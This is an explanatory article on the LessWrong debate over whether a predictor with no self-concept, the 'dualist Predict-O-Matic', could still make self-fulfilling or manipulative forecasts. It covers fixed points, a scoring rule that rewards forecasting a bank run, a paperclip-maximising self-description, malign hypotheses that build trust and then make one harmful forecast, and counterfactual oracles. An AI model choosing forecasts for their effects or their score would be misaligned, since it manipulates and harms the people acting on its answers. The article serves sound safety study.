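# The Dualist Predict-O-Matic: can a predictor escape self-fulfilling manipulation?

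## What is the dualist Predict-O-Matic, and why might it not manipulate anyone?

The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary machine that answers any question about the future. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, invented it for a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published on the web forum LessWrong on 15 October 2019. In the story, the machine is built only for accuracy, people act on its forecasts, and the characters argue about whether it would end up steering the events it forecasts. Two days later, John Maxwell replied on LessWrong that the machine would not, by default, seek out forecasts that make themselves true, because it would have no special concept of itself. Its model of the world might well include the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat the Predict-O-Matic like any other object. Maxwell called this machine a dualist, after Descartes, who held that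 the mind is separate from the physical world. He also offered $100 for a crisp account of how it could still go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won the prize, as Maxwell (2019) reported in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*.

In this dispute, manipulation means choosing a forecast because of what announcing it will bring about. A forecast can make itself true even if the predictor didn't choose it for that reason. For example, a gloomy columnist can start a panic without wanting one.

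### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers use the word oracle for an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. Such a system appeals to them because, without hands or an internet connection, it seems to have little scope for harm. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that however well its builders isolate it, people still receive its answers and act on them. Their main worry is a very capable system that persuades people to release it, but an oracle's answers can affect the world even if it stays confined. If an oracle forecasts that a share will rise, investors who trust it will buy, which pushes the price up.

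They also give a numerical example in which investors and customers read an oracle's forecast of a company's profit. The company then makes 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would otherwise have made 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, it makes 7.8. If the oracle forecasts 7.8 instead, the company makes 8.88. If the oracle keeps correcting its forecast in this way, the forecast settles at 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is a *fixed point*. In symbols, if f(p) is the probability of an event once the forecast p is public, a fixed point is any p for which f(p) = p.

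LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a prophecy self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true, and self-refuting if making it lowers that chance. For the Predict-O-Matic, it is more useful to call a forecast self-fulfilling only if it comes true partly because somebody announced it and a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. Because people's reactions can't move the moon, an eclipse forecast is trivially a fixed point but not self-fulfilling.

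Finance has a famous real case of a prediction that helped make itself true. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, and in 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what that right should cost. *An Equation And Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts that Black and Scholes found only an approximate fit when they checked the formula against a New York broker's diaries, and that prices on the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973, were at first even further off. By the second half of the decade, the gap in Chicago was too small to matter economically, partly because traders were using the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices. They sold options that looked overpriced by the sheet and bought cheap ones on the same share to cover the risk, which pushed prices towards those on the sheet.

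*Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concludes that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to profit from price differences, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed. Nicolas Brisset (2017) argues that the formula never became fully self-fulfilling, and cites the crash of 1987 as evidence. Other things were also changing, including the cost of trading, which the formula had assumed to be zero, so the episode cannot show that an arbitrary set of numbers would have worked. But it does separate whether a formula helps make itself true from why it was chosen. Black and Scholes derived theirs from assumptions about how share prices move and what a hedged investment must earn, and did not pick it because traders would make it come true.

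### A bank with two honest forecasts

The choice of forecast matters when more than one would be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simplified version of the example, depositors stay fairly calm if the paper announces a probability below 50%, and the chance of a run is then 10%. If the paper announces 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 98%. Both 10% and 98% are fixed points, so a forecaster who knew how depositors react could honestly announce either one.

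Now score the forecasts. One common method counts a run as 1 and no run as 0, and squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so that low scores are best. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p = q. The second is the unpredictability of the event itself, which is largest for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain event. Normally a forecaster cannot change the second term, so the best policy is to report q. Squared error is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest reporting is best provided the forecast does not affect the event. But if announcing the forecast changes q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term.

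| Announced forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 60% | 98% | 0.164 |
| 98% | 98% | about 0.02 |

A machine that picks forecasts for their score will choose the forecast that causes a bank run, because a nearly certain disaster is easier to predict than a calm that is slightly uncertain. The scoring rule doesn't account for the savings people would lose.

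Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, when there are several fixed points, a strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report scores best) never gives the best score to a fixed point that lies between others. With two possible outcomes, the best-scoring honest forecast is therefore either the highest or the lowest available probability. In their bank example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, 60% scores worse than the other two, which tie at 0.09. The predictor in the simpler example therefore favours disaster because of the particular numbers, not because disasters are inherently more predictable. If calm had meant a 1% chance of a run, the same predictor would have chosen calm.

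Suppose instead that a machine only extrapolates from the past, and its records come from quiet years when nobody published such forecasts and one bank in ten suffered a run. It forecasts a 10% chance of a run, depositors stay calm, and the forecast is right. The forecast is self-fulfilling by the strict definition, because announcing 98% would have caused a run, but the machine did not choose the forecast for being self-fulfilling.

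The machine can still do harm. If its records come from a bad decade, when six banks in ten suffered runs, it will output 60%. Depositors panic when they see a number above 50%, and the chance of a run rises to 98%. The forecast is wrong and does real damage, but it isn't manipulation.

### Maxwell's case for the dualist

Demski's characters are, in effect, arguing about which of these machines they have built. An intern raises the problem of how the Predict-O-Matic chooses among several self-consistent predictions. A mathematician answers that training only adjusts the machine's outputs to look more like past observations, which is different from working strategically towards a reward. An economist compares the arrangement to a prediction market. Demski later explained that he was much less certain than any of them, and that he partly meant the ending to show that nobody had got it right.

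Maxwell started from how learning algorithms behave at present. When the data happens to describe the algorithm itself, the algorithm looks for patterns in it just as it would in data about rainfall. He thought it reasonable to guess that this would stay true as algorithms improved, and that the case deserved a close look either way. He suspected that this would change only if somebody wrote special code to find the machine in its own world-model (its internal picture of how the world is and how it works) and treat that entry differently. Several of his readers disagreed, and expected a capable learner to acquire a sense of self without such code.

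Next, Maxwell supposes that the machine reasons in a particular way. It keeps a blurry model of the entire world, and for each question it "zooms in" on whatever matters most to the answer, then on whatever matters most inside that, and so on. With the bank, it might zoom in on the depositors, then on the newspaper they read, and then on the source of the newspaper's forecasts, something called the Predict-O-Matic. To work out what the Predict-O-Matic will forecast, the machine simulates it, and the simulated machine, faced with the same question, starts its own simulation. Unless something stops it, this never ends. Maxwell says the result is useless, though not necessarily dangerous.

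(Demski objected in the comments that this zooming procedure is very different from most modern machine learning, and Maxwell could offer only a loose analogy in its defence. The objection costs him less than it might seem to, because the endless regress threatens any predictor that tries to simulate itself in full, whatever route it took to get there.)

A less naive design would break the loop. A monitoring program might detect a simulation that uses computing time without returning anything, and replace it with a cruder one. Or the machine might lack the data for a detailed model of itself. In both cases it ends up with a low-resolution self-model, like a description by a journalist who knows nothing about the machinery. Maxwell's example of such a description is that the Predict-O-Matic has a history of making negative self-fulfilling prophecies.

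A machine with that description of itself may well forecast that it will keep making gloomy prophecies, with terrible results, and publishing that forecast might help make it come true. But the machine reached the forecast the same way it would reach one about a politician with a long record of broken promises. The argument rests on the fact that it did not work out how the public would react to each possible forecast and then choose one that would come true. Maxwell adds that people could use the machine to work on the problem, by asking it whether the bad prophecies will continue if they take some particular action.

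This is only modest comfort to depositors, because a run empties the bank even if it began with an innocent extrapolation. But if Maxwell's argument works, it removes a systematic pull toward more predictable outcomes. A machine that chooses forecasts for their score favors the more predictable outcome at every bank it assesses, while the extrapolating machine errs in whichever direction its records lean. Its errors therefore depend heavily on what it has learned about itself from those records, and "its forecasts tend to be gloomy" is only one of the rough descriptions it might have learned.

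### Why a fixed point takes extra machinery

Maxwell also makes an argument about timing. In the parable, the engineer suggests that the probability of an observation, given the prediction of it, is just the probability of an event given that same event. That probability must be one, so any forecast would seem certain to come true. Maxwell replies that the machine does not have its forecast while still computing it, and that having it sooner would require time travel. He suggests talking here about a predictive model and its input data instead of a Predict-O-Matic. The model computes its forecast from data that do not include that forecast.

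He then describes a case where the trouble does arise. A well-known stock analyst believes that Acme Corp is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that the column would make investors dump the stock, which probably wouldn't be overvalued any more in a month. Because the forecast would refute itself, the analyst scraps the column and looks for a column c such that w(c) = c, where w is the world's response. This means that what the column predicts still happens after the world reads it. The condition is the same as f(p) = p, with a whole newspaper column in place of a single number.

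The analyst checked each column against a world in which people had read it, and discarded the ones that failed until one passed. Plain forecasting requires neither the check nor the search. By the definition above, this already counts as mild manipulation, because the analyst chooses a column for what will happen once it is in print, even if the only motive is to avoid looking foolish. A predictor that neither checks nor searches does not choose its forecasts this way, and it has no reputation to protect. It could even forecast that the Predict-O-Matic will announce something other than what it actually announces. That would be a mistake like getting the rainfall wrong, not a self-contradiction.

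Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI that falls somewhere between the analyst and the naive predictor. It is trained purely on historical data and never learned to consider the effects of its own predictions, but its world-model happens to handle those effects correctly. The AI tries to match its forecast to its world-model, but the world-model then updates on the forecast, so the AI has to adjust the forecast again. It stops only at a fixed point, where the two agree. In the bank example, a machine that started from 30% would move to 10% and stay there, while one that started from 60% would move to 98%. Where it ends up depends on where it began, because it never compares the scores of the two fixed points. This somewhat weakens the idea that fixed points need a deliberate search, but it doesn't undermine Maxwell's more important point that the process has no bias towards the bank run.

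Maxwell rules this loop out by assumption. The data must stay static while the machine computes a forecast, and nobody may rerun the model with its first answer among the inputs. He offers no guarantee for a machine that draws on observations of its own prediction process while it predicts. In the comments, he clarified that he meant ordinary training on a fixed collection of past cases. These conditions are reasonable for one forecast at a time, but they are harder to maintain for a machine that many people consult every day, because its earlier forecasts become part of the news it uses for later ones.

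### Byrnes's oracle with no concept of "me"

Earlier in 2019, Steven Byrnes had proposed a design for a similar system in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. His system would take in data about the world, perhaps everything on the internet, and learn to fill in the parts its trainers had hidden. The resulting world-model would contain no concept of "me". He contrasts this system with a traditional reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to earn a reward and whose models represent its own actions separately.

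Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from news stories that a new AI project is using that supercomputer, but it will not conclude that it is that project, because its model has no concept of self.

Such a system is awkward to query because it has no concept of receiving questions or giving answers. Byrnes suggested that programmers write an ordinary, unintelligent interface that searches the world-model directly. To find a cure for cancer, they would have the interface search for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. If a university scientist in that scenario combines therapy X with therapy Y, people can then do the same. Byrnes thought such a system could not manipulate anyone, because it would not know that it was a computation running in the physical universe.

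Byrnes also considers what would happen after the oracle succeeded. Newspapers would run stories about the famous oracle in Mexico, the oracle would read them, and its world-model would then have to include oracles. If it were next asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might describe the scientists in Mexico consulting their machine. This is the same regress that Maxwell runs into, and Byrnes resolves it the same way. The system cannot simulate itself perfectly, so it uses an approximate model based on public information, and he sees no reason to expect that model's predictions about the system to be correct. Trouble would arise if the model wrongly represented the oracle in Mexico as manipulative. Byrnes thinks that would be a bizarrely specific error, but he recommends asking for a cure found by people with no access to any AI oracle, just in case.

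The two machines look much alike as described, and both may hold a good deal of information about the computer they run on. They differ in whether they can also hold the fact that this computer is the one doing the calculation. Byrnes's design has to exclude that fact. He imagined programmers marking some variables as knowledge of the world and others as knowledge of the self, and preventing the two from mixing, perhaps with a mathematical proof that they never do. Maxwell's dualist has no such prohibition. In the comments, he compared its position to that of an aspiring neuroscientist, who has to learn about their own brain by observation, just as they learn about anyone else's. A neuroscientist still knows which brain is their own, so the dualist could perhaps hold the fact that Byrnes's design excludes, as long as nothing in the machine treated it differently from other facts.

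Maxwell's follow-up mentions a third possibility, a predictor with no self-knowledge, "not even the dualist kind". Its model of the world would not include itself under any description, so it would not know about the computer in Mexico.

The designs also need different kinds of evidence. Maxwell guessed how ordinary learning algorithms behave when nobody interferes, and a single algorithm that developed a sense of self without special code would count against his guess. Byrnes needed a guarantee, and he had to retreat from two of his own examples. He had claimed that any system that takes an input, runs a fixed computation and prints the result is unaware of itself, but he later decided that this did not fit his definition. He had also cited a hypothetical computer that searches all possible prediction programs for the one that best accounts for the data. The search has no concept of "me",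 but Byrnes came to see that this settles little, because the program it finds makes the predictions and might have such a concept. Commenters doubted that anybody could tell in advance whether it would.

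## How can forecasts fulfil themselves if the predictor has no self?

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Maxwell offered $100 to the first commenter who could crisply explain how his machine might go wrong before he published his own answer. Entries had to defeat his specific argument, so general worries about AI did not qualify. He eventually paid Bunthut $110, including $10 of interest because his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, came out late, in November 2019. By then he and his commenters had found several ways for a machine without a self to issue self-fulfilling forecasts. Bunthut's involves something that picks the outcome, which most of the others lack.

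### The box and the paperclips

Bunthut's machine has a rough description of a metal box on a desk. According to the description, the box always makes a self-fulfilling forecast, choosing the one that leads to the most paperclips (a stock example in AI safety of a pointless goal) if several are available. The box is the machine itself, but the machine doesn't need to represent that fact.

The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on what the box says, so the machine first predicts what the box will say. Suppose that an owner who hears "90%" looks after the archive, giving it a 90% chance of surviving, while an owner who hears "20%" neglects it, leaving it with a 20% chance. Either forecast would fulfil itself. But an owner who expects to lose the digital records will keep more on paper and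 use more paper clips, so the machine predicts that the box will say 20%. It then calculates that the owner will neglect the archive, leaving it with a 20% chance of survival, and outputs 20%.

Maxwell had argued that a machine cannot use its own forecast while still computing it, because that would require time travel. Bunthut's machine avoids this problem by using a rule about the box that is simple enough to work through without simulating anything. The rule is also accurate, because "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple". Unlike a wrong description of the weather, a wrong description of the machine's own forecasts can come true, because the machine uses that description to produce them.

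Byrnes had thought that an oracle would have to make a bizarrely specific error to picture itself as manipulative. Bunthut doesn't explain how a machine would come to believe that it picks forecasts to maximise paperclips, and ordinary records would hardly suggest it. But the example does show that later evidence would not correct the error, since every new forecast would be consistent with that belief. The same would be true if the machine believed that it minimised paperclips, or that it picked whichever forecast left its owner happiest.

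The machine has no goal of its own concerning paperclips, and it would give different answers if the box were described differently. But its calculation compares possible announcements by their consequences and outputs the one that ranks highest. This counts as manipulation under the definition used in this dispute, even though the choosing happens inside the machine's model of a box.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, described a related danger in the same comment thread. A predictor that weighs many hypotheses may include some that amount to intelligent agents with goals. Such a hypothesis could gain weight by forecasting accurately for a long time, then produce one forecast designed to have irreversible effects. The predictor would give the hypothesis less weight if that forecast proved false, though perhaps too late to prevent those effects, and even more weight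 if the forecast fulfilled itself.

### A learner that drifts

Kosoy's main example has no agent. Her machine answers by picking one outcome at random, weighted by the probabilities it currently assigns. She thought this was the sensible format for questions with long answers, such as what the next American president will say at the inauguration. A complete list of possible speeches with their probabilities would be impossibly long, and the most likely speech would be very atypical.

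The simplified example has only two outcomes, A and B. When the machine announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. When it announces B, B always happens. The machine's model treats its announcements as having no effect and every round as having the same fixed odds, like tosses of a biased coin. Its only task is to estimate those odds.

Let f be the share of rounds in which the machine announces B. B then happens in all of those rounds, and in 1% of the remaining 1 − f. The share of rounds in which B happens is therefore

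f′ = 0.01(1 − f) + f.

This is larger than f by 0.01(1 − f), which is positive unless f is 1. If the machine predicts B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so the machine slightly raises its estimate of B's probability and predicts B slightly more often. f can settle only at 1, where the machine always predicts B. The only condition Kosoy's claim places on the machine's starting beliefs is that they give some probability to every range of possible odds.

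The formula gives the direction of the drift but not its speed, which can be very low. If the machine gives every past round equal weight, each new round moves its estimate less than the one before, and the average share of A announcements after n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−0.01. Halving that share takes about 2^100 times as many rounds as the machine has already had. If the machine instead replaced its estimate after each large batch of rounds with the frequency in that batch, halving the share would take only about 69 batches.

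Total lock-in also requires B to happen every time it is announced. If B followed its announcement only 98% of the time, the machine would settle where f = 0.01(1 − f) + 0.98f, which gives f = 1/3. It would then announce A, now the more reliable of the two, in two rounds out of three. So a tendency toward predictable outcomes, which Maxwell's dualist was supposed to lack, returns even though the machine never compares A with B. This happens only if the machine keeps learning from events its announcements have influenced.

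### A person who follows the forecast

Demski described a similar loop between the Predict-O-Matic and a user who often asks it what they are going to do, and tends to do it if they can see how. At first the machine predicts this person like anyone else. Its answers make the person's behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the new regularities, and its next answers make the behaviour more regular still. Over time, the forecasts that work best as suggestions persist.

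In Demski's view, the predictor and the person together effectively carry out an optimisation, even though neither is looking for a fixed point. This favours forecasts that the person finds easy to follow. If someone asks every evening whether they will cook or order a pizza, the pizza forecast probably has an advantage, whether or not pizza is good for them.

A machine that has learned how such loops usually go may anticipate part of the process and "jump ahead" to a forecast near the end of it. More of the convergence then happens inside the machine and less over months of conversation. Demski noted that this isn't formally a search for fixed points and offers much weaker guarantees of finding one. But it blurs Maxwell's distinction between plain forecasting and the stock analyst who tests columns until he finds one whose forecast would still hold once published. The machine can forecast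 the endpoint without preferring it, because it only has to be good at predicting where people in such loops end up.

Demski also doubted that the time-travel argument rules out as much as Maxwell thought. A machine whose forecasts follow regular patterns could often roughly predict its own next forecast, though its predictions would become inaccurate if they started to shift the forecasts too quickly. He warned that a system might make self-fulfilling prophecies even if it doesn't search for fixed points. It might converge on fixed points anyway, or it might keep giving inconsistent answers forever.

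### Superpredictors

Maxwell's own answer was a machine with a description of some predictor: its workings are unknown, but its forecasts never seem to fail. The predictor might be the machine itself or a different one. Maxwell called anything that fits this description a superpredictor.

The belief can lead to self-fulfilling forecasts when the machine forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until the parts agree. Suppose the draft has the superpredictor announcing X. The machine works out that people's reactions to X would bring about X′ instead. Because it believes superpredictors are always right, it changes the announcement to X′. Reactions to X′ would in turn bring about X″, so the machine keeps revising until the announcement and the outcome match.

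A commenter asked how forecasts could fulfil themselves with two identical machines on a table, each knowing everything about the other and nothing about itself. In Maxwell's reply, machine A has good evidence that machine B is extremely accurate, and somebody important is about to consult B on a decision. Scenarios in which B says nothing or is wrong are therefore implausible. A revises its prediction of B's forecast to fit the events it predicts, then revises those events to fit the forecast, until it reaches a fixed point.

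While writing this out, Maxwell noticed that a revision that repairs one half of the story may spoil the other, so small improvements won't necessarily lead to a fixed point. He still expected a good search to reach one, because fixed points are among the most plausible stories. He also thought a machine could avoid revisions by keeping a million drafts going at once, each with a different forecast from B, and dropping those in which B turns out to be wrong. All the remaining drafts would contain a self-fulfilling forecast.

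This procedure doesn't compare futures by how good they would be for anyone or how easy they would be to forecast, but its search for plausible stories can still introduce a bias. A detailed story is only as plausible as its steps. Suppose a bank run follows 98% of the time when B forecasts one, while calm follows 90% of the time when B forecasts calm. If A has no other evidence about which forecast B will make, the story with the bank run is slightly more plausible. Drawing one of the surviving stories at random, in proportion to its plausibility, would weaken that bias but not remove it.

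Maxwell found that the endless regress can itself also lead to a self-fulfilling forecast. If the machine underestimates its own computing power, it simulates a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a weaker one still, until the copy at the bottom crashes. The copy above that one forecasts a world in which the Predict-O-Matic has crashed and issued no forecast. The next copy up forecasts a world in which that first forecast has been issued, and so on to the top. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's company example, each layer would correct the profit forecast once, and ten layers above the first forecast it would be within 0.03 of the fixed point.

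Repeated questioning has the same effect, but more slowly. The operators ask a question, the answer enters the machine's data and changes its next answer, and they keep asking until the answers stop changing. Maxwell thought a machine might foresee this process and give the final answer immediately, as in Demski's loop, although a sufficiently detailed forecast would also show people the process and give them a chance to avoid the result. Two machines that read each other's forecasts could move toward a fixed point in the same way, even if neither has any knowledge of itself.

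### Self-reference without a regress

These routes depend on shortcuts, crashes or repetition because a machine cannot finish a complete simulation of itself. But there is a mathematical way for a machine to answer questions about itself without simulating anything. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle, which in the theory of computation is a device that programs can consult. This oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M can consult the same oracle.

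The difficult case is a program that asks the oracle whether it will probably output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always says yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues let the oracle answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, which here is one half. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and neither answer counts as wrong. They prove that a single oracle can answer all questions of this kind consistently. They wanted to treat the players in a game as parts of the world no more special than rocks or clouds, which is very close to how Maxwell's dualist treats the Predict-O-Matic.

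*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the idea to prediction. Its predictor weighs every hypothesis that a program with access to the oracle can express, and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. These hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts. For example, one might predict that every second digit in a sequence repeats the digit before it, and use the predictor's own forecast for all the others. That forecast is just another computable quantity in the hypothesis, and nothing needs to label it "mine". The predictor is an idealisation, though. Programs can approximate a reflective oracle better and better, but in general they cannot determine how close the approximation is.

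Removing the regress doesn't determine which fixed point the predictor announces. Take a program that asks the oracle whether it will probably output 1, then outputs the answer. The oracle is consistent if it always answers yes, always answers no, or gives each answer half the time, and its definition doesn't favour any of these. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar practical case. If a language model treats the text it is predicting as its own output, almost anything it writes will be a correct prediction.

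### Asking the question differently

Maxwell's main remedy was to ask for a forecast assuming that people will ignore it, take no action, and ignore any other superpredictors. Under that assumption, announcing the forecast changes nothing, so there is only one correct answer. If people don't like the answer, they can ask what would happen if they took a particular action.

Armstrong and O'Rourke build the same assumption into the scoring. Their counterfactual oracle usually receives no reward, and its operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer, waits for the event, and scores the answer automatically. Only unread answers can receive a reward, so the oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. This works even if the oracle chooses its answers for their score, provided it cannot tamper with the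 automatic scoring. The outcome must also become known even when the answer stays hidden. If the question is whether a treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment without seeing the answer.

They tested the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network that learned only from the hidden episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but stayed above zero when people read the forecasts, because publishing a forecast changed the profits. For a company that would make 25 without publicity, the trained network forecasts 25, but the company makes 32.5 once that forecast is published.

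Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the arrangement can also fail if people hide one oracle's answer and then ask another oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer instead.

Hubinger and his co-authors generalise that problem. Even if everyone ignores a predictor's output, other predictors may be forecasting what it would have predicted, and people may act on those forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think it necessary to ask about worlds that contain no powerful AI. A commenter had suggested to Maxwell combining such a question, much like the one Byrnes recommends, with a system that doesn't model itself or its past forecasts, and Maxwell answered that it could work.

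A predictor looks for the most likely explanation of whatever it has to assume. People seldom ignore a powerful forecasting machine, so if a question assumes that they do, the explanation may be that a deceptive AI has already taken over. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a less suspicious premise, in which people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and the question assumes that it did. The predictor might still infer that someone had tampered with the generator. The question could also include a disaster that destroys the chip factories, to make a world without powerful AI more believable. But if the premise is less likely than a hidden superintelligence that could fake it, the hidden superintelligence becomes the better explanation.

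This also gives Bunthut's box a more realistic origin. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, and from a machine by 2022. Similarly, a predictor that has to continue a brilliant piece of research may infer that an AI wrote it, and then imitate what that AI would write, including any attempt to manipulate the reader. The predictor itself doesn't need to be superintelligent or aim to manipulate anyone. When the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write an article about the future of AI, the text ended by crediting "an AI writer". This is only a hint that the model inferred an AI author, since OpenAI's later training may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI.

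Bunthut had doubts about questions that assume an action. Suppose the owner asks, "If I copy everything to tape, will the records survive?" The machine bases its answer on the futures in which the owner does so. If in most of those futures the owner is following a forecast from the paperclip box, copying to tape will look like a bad idea, even if it would have helped an owner who thought of it independently. The doubt goes away if the owner is certain not to consult the box again before the outcome is known.

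Bunthut's alternative was to ask only whether X will happen "if I do Y now", with no time to learn anything between hearing the forecast and acting. The forecast then can't influence whether Y happens, but it can still influence what comes afterwards. An owner who hears that the tapes have a 90% chance of lasting, for example, may never check them again. The wording is therefore safest for outcomes that follow quickly or that nobody can alter later. Bunthut also expected the wording to fail when many people act on their own Predict-O-Matics, unless they coordinate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a further problem if the machine chooses its forecasts for their score, which is that it can influence which action people take by misreporting what some of the actions would lead to.

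More recent proposals let the forecast affect the world and focus on what picks the fixed point. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for building AI that only predicts and explains, concedes that such a system could in effect choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the oracle report a set covering all the self-fulfilling values, so that it never has to pick one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a program outside the predictor picks one, using explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, one criterion could be that calm is better than a run.

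## Would a powerful learned predictor stay unaware of itself?

Maxwell's case depends on a guess that learning algorithms will keep treating themselves like any other object unless somebody writes special code. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagreed in the comments on Maxwell's post. He expected ordinary training to produce what Maxwell had called an "ego".

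### Hubinger's argument from simplicity

Suppose the training data contain so much information about the predictor that it has to form some model of itself. Much the same information about how the Predict-O-Matic reaches its conclusions is then stored twice, in the machinery that makes its forecasts and in its world-model. Hubinger argued that machine learning favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make forecasts and to represent itself. Training should therefore merge the two, and he took the merged version to be Maxwell's ego.

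Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machinery takes a million bits to describe and an equally accurate outside model of it takes another million. A rule to use the machine's own conclusion wherever the Predict-O-Matic's forecast is needed might take a hundred bits, which would save almost all of the second million. But if a rough description, such as "its forecasts usually come true", is enough to fit the data, the outside model is already short and merging the two saves almost nothing. So the argument is strongest for a predictor with rich data about itself, and much weaker for the low-resolution self-model that Maxwell had in mind.

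Maxwell agreed that learning mostly favours simple models, but thought Hubinger was assuming what he needed to show. He argued that training data usually don't describe the algorithm that learns from them, and that a model doesn't automatically know its own code, just as having a brain doesn't teach people how brains work. Hubinger answered that a predictor with no data about itself would have no self-model, dualist or otherwise. He added that people who know little about brains still have very good models of themselves, and connect those models with their own actions. He was also puzzled that Maxwell found the comparison with a neuroscientist reassuring, since neuroscientists have goals and act on them.

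Maxwell suggested that evolution added the human ego and that thinking doesn't require it. People who meditate or take psychedelic drugs sometimes report losing their ego, and the ego extends to parts of the body that do no thinking but matter for survival. This is some evidence that a mind can work without an ego, but it doesn't show which kind of mind training would produce.

His comparison with zip, the file-compression program, addresses Hubinger's argument more directly. When zip compresses its own source code, the file doesn't shrink to almost nothing just because zip "already knows about itself". Hubinger replied that this measures the wrong thing, because the pressure towards simplicity acts on the model, not the dataset. Programmers wrote zip's method by hand, whereas GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, started with only a general architecture and learned everything about how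 to predict through training.

A fairer comparison might be a self-extracting archive, a file that carries its own unpacking program. If the archive also has to contain a printout of that program, it can save space by copying the program it already carries. But it has to be able to read its own code, which a neural network ordinarily can't do. Maxwell made a similar point with a thought experiment in which some of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are hidden and the network has to work them out from the others in the same layer. It would do terribly, because nobody trained it for that. Hubinger accepted this but thought it irrelevant, since the network may not understand its weights but does understand its own predictive process, and so doesn't need to store that information a second time.

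At this point Maxwell thought they agreed. A predictor might have "an unusually easy time modeling itself in certain ways" and still have no awareness of itself as an entity. Someone who comes across a stapler will assume it works like other staplers, but not that they are all the same object. They might eventually guess that a single stapler keeps moving around the office, but only if they recognise it as a thing each time they see it. A predictor might never recognise its own prediction machinery as a thing at all. In the last reply of the exchange, Hubinger disagreed, saying that pressure towards simple models implies that predictors won't be dualist in Maxwell's sense.

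Hubinger and Maxwell disagreed partly because they meant different things by "ego". Hubinger meant shared machinery, while Maxwell had originally meant special treatment for one entry in the world-model. Suppose the predictor has to guess the rain forecast in tomorrow's Predict-O-Matic bulletin, and uses its own estimate. This saves space, but the predictor could use the same shortcut for any good forecaster, including the national weather service, without believing that it is that forecaster. Simplicity is therefore a clearer reason to expect shared machinery than a sense of identity. Still, the shortcut only roughly matches the weather service's forecasts, whereas it reproduces even the Predict-O-Matic's mistakes. A learner with enough data would have a reason to represent that difference, and if it did, Hubinger's conclusion would nearly follow.

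### Can anyone build a predictor without a self?

Byrnes, who had proposed the oracle with no concept of "me", also disagreed with Maxwell about whether a predictor would stay unaware of itself by default. He didn't expect it to, though he thought that a system we could know would stay unaware, however much it learned, would be a giant leap towards solving AI alignment. He argued that a system able to discover that one law covers both planets and apples should also discover the analogy between its own processing and other minds. Even slight self-awareness would therefore grow into deep introspection, and he thought the only way to prevent this was to leave self-awareness out from the beginning.

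Maxwell suspected that intelligence and introspection might be independent. By 2019, algorithms outperformed people at some tasks, but he knew of none that had spontaneously begun to introspect. He also asked why it would be a problem for a machine to find analogies between its own hardware and its human operator.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a more practical doubt in the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. He granted that such an oracle would probably avoid the dangers of an AI with goals, but said that nobody had any idea how to build one. A learner trained for accuracy can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world, which is the fact Byrnes wanted to keep out. Shah thought that two of Byrnes's three examples could well become aware of themselves: a descendant of GPT-2, and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex, which sounded to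 him like a description of humans.

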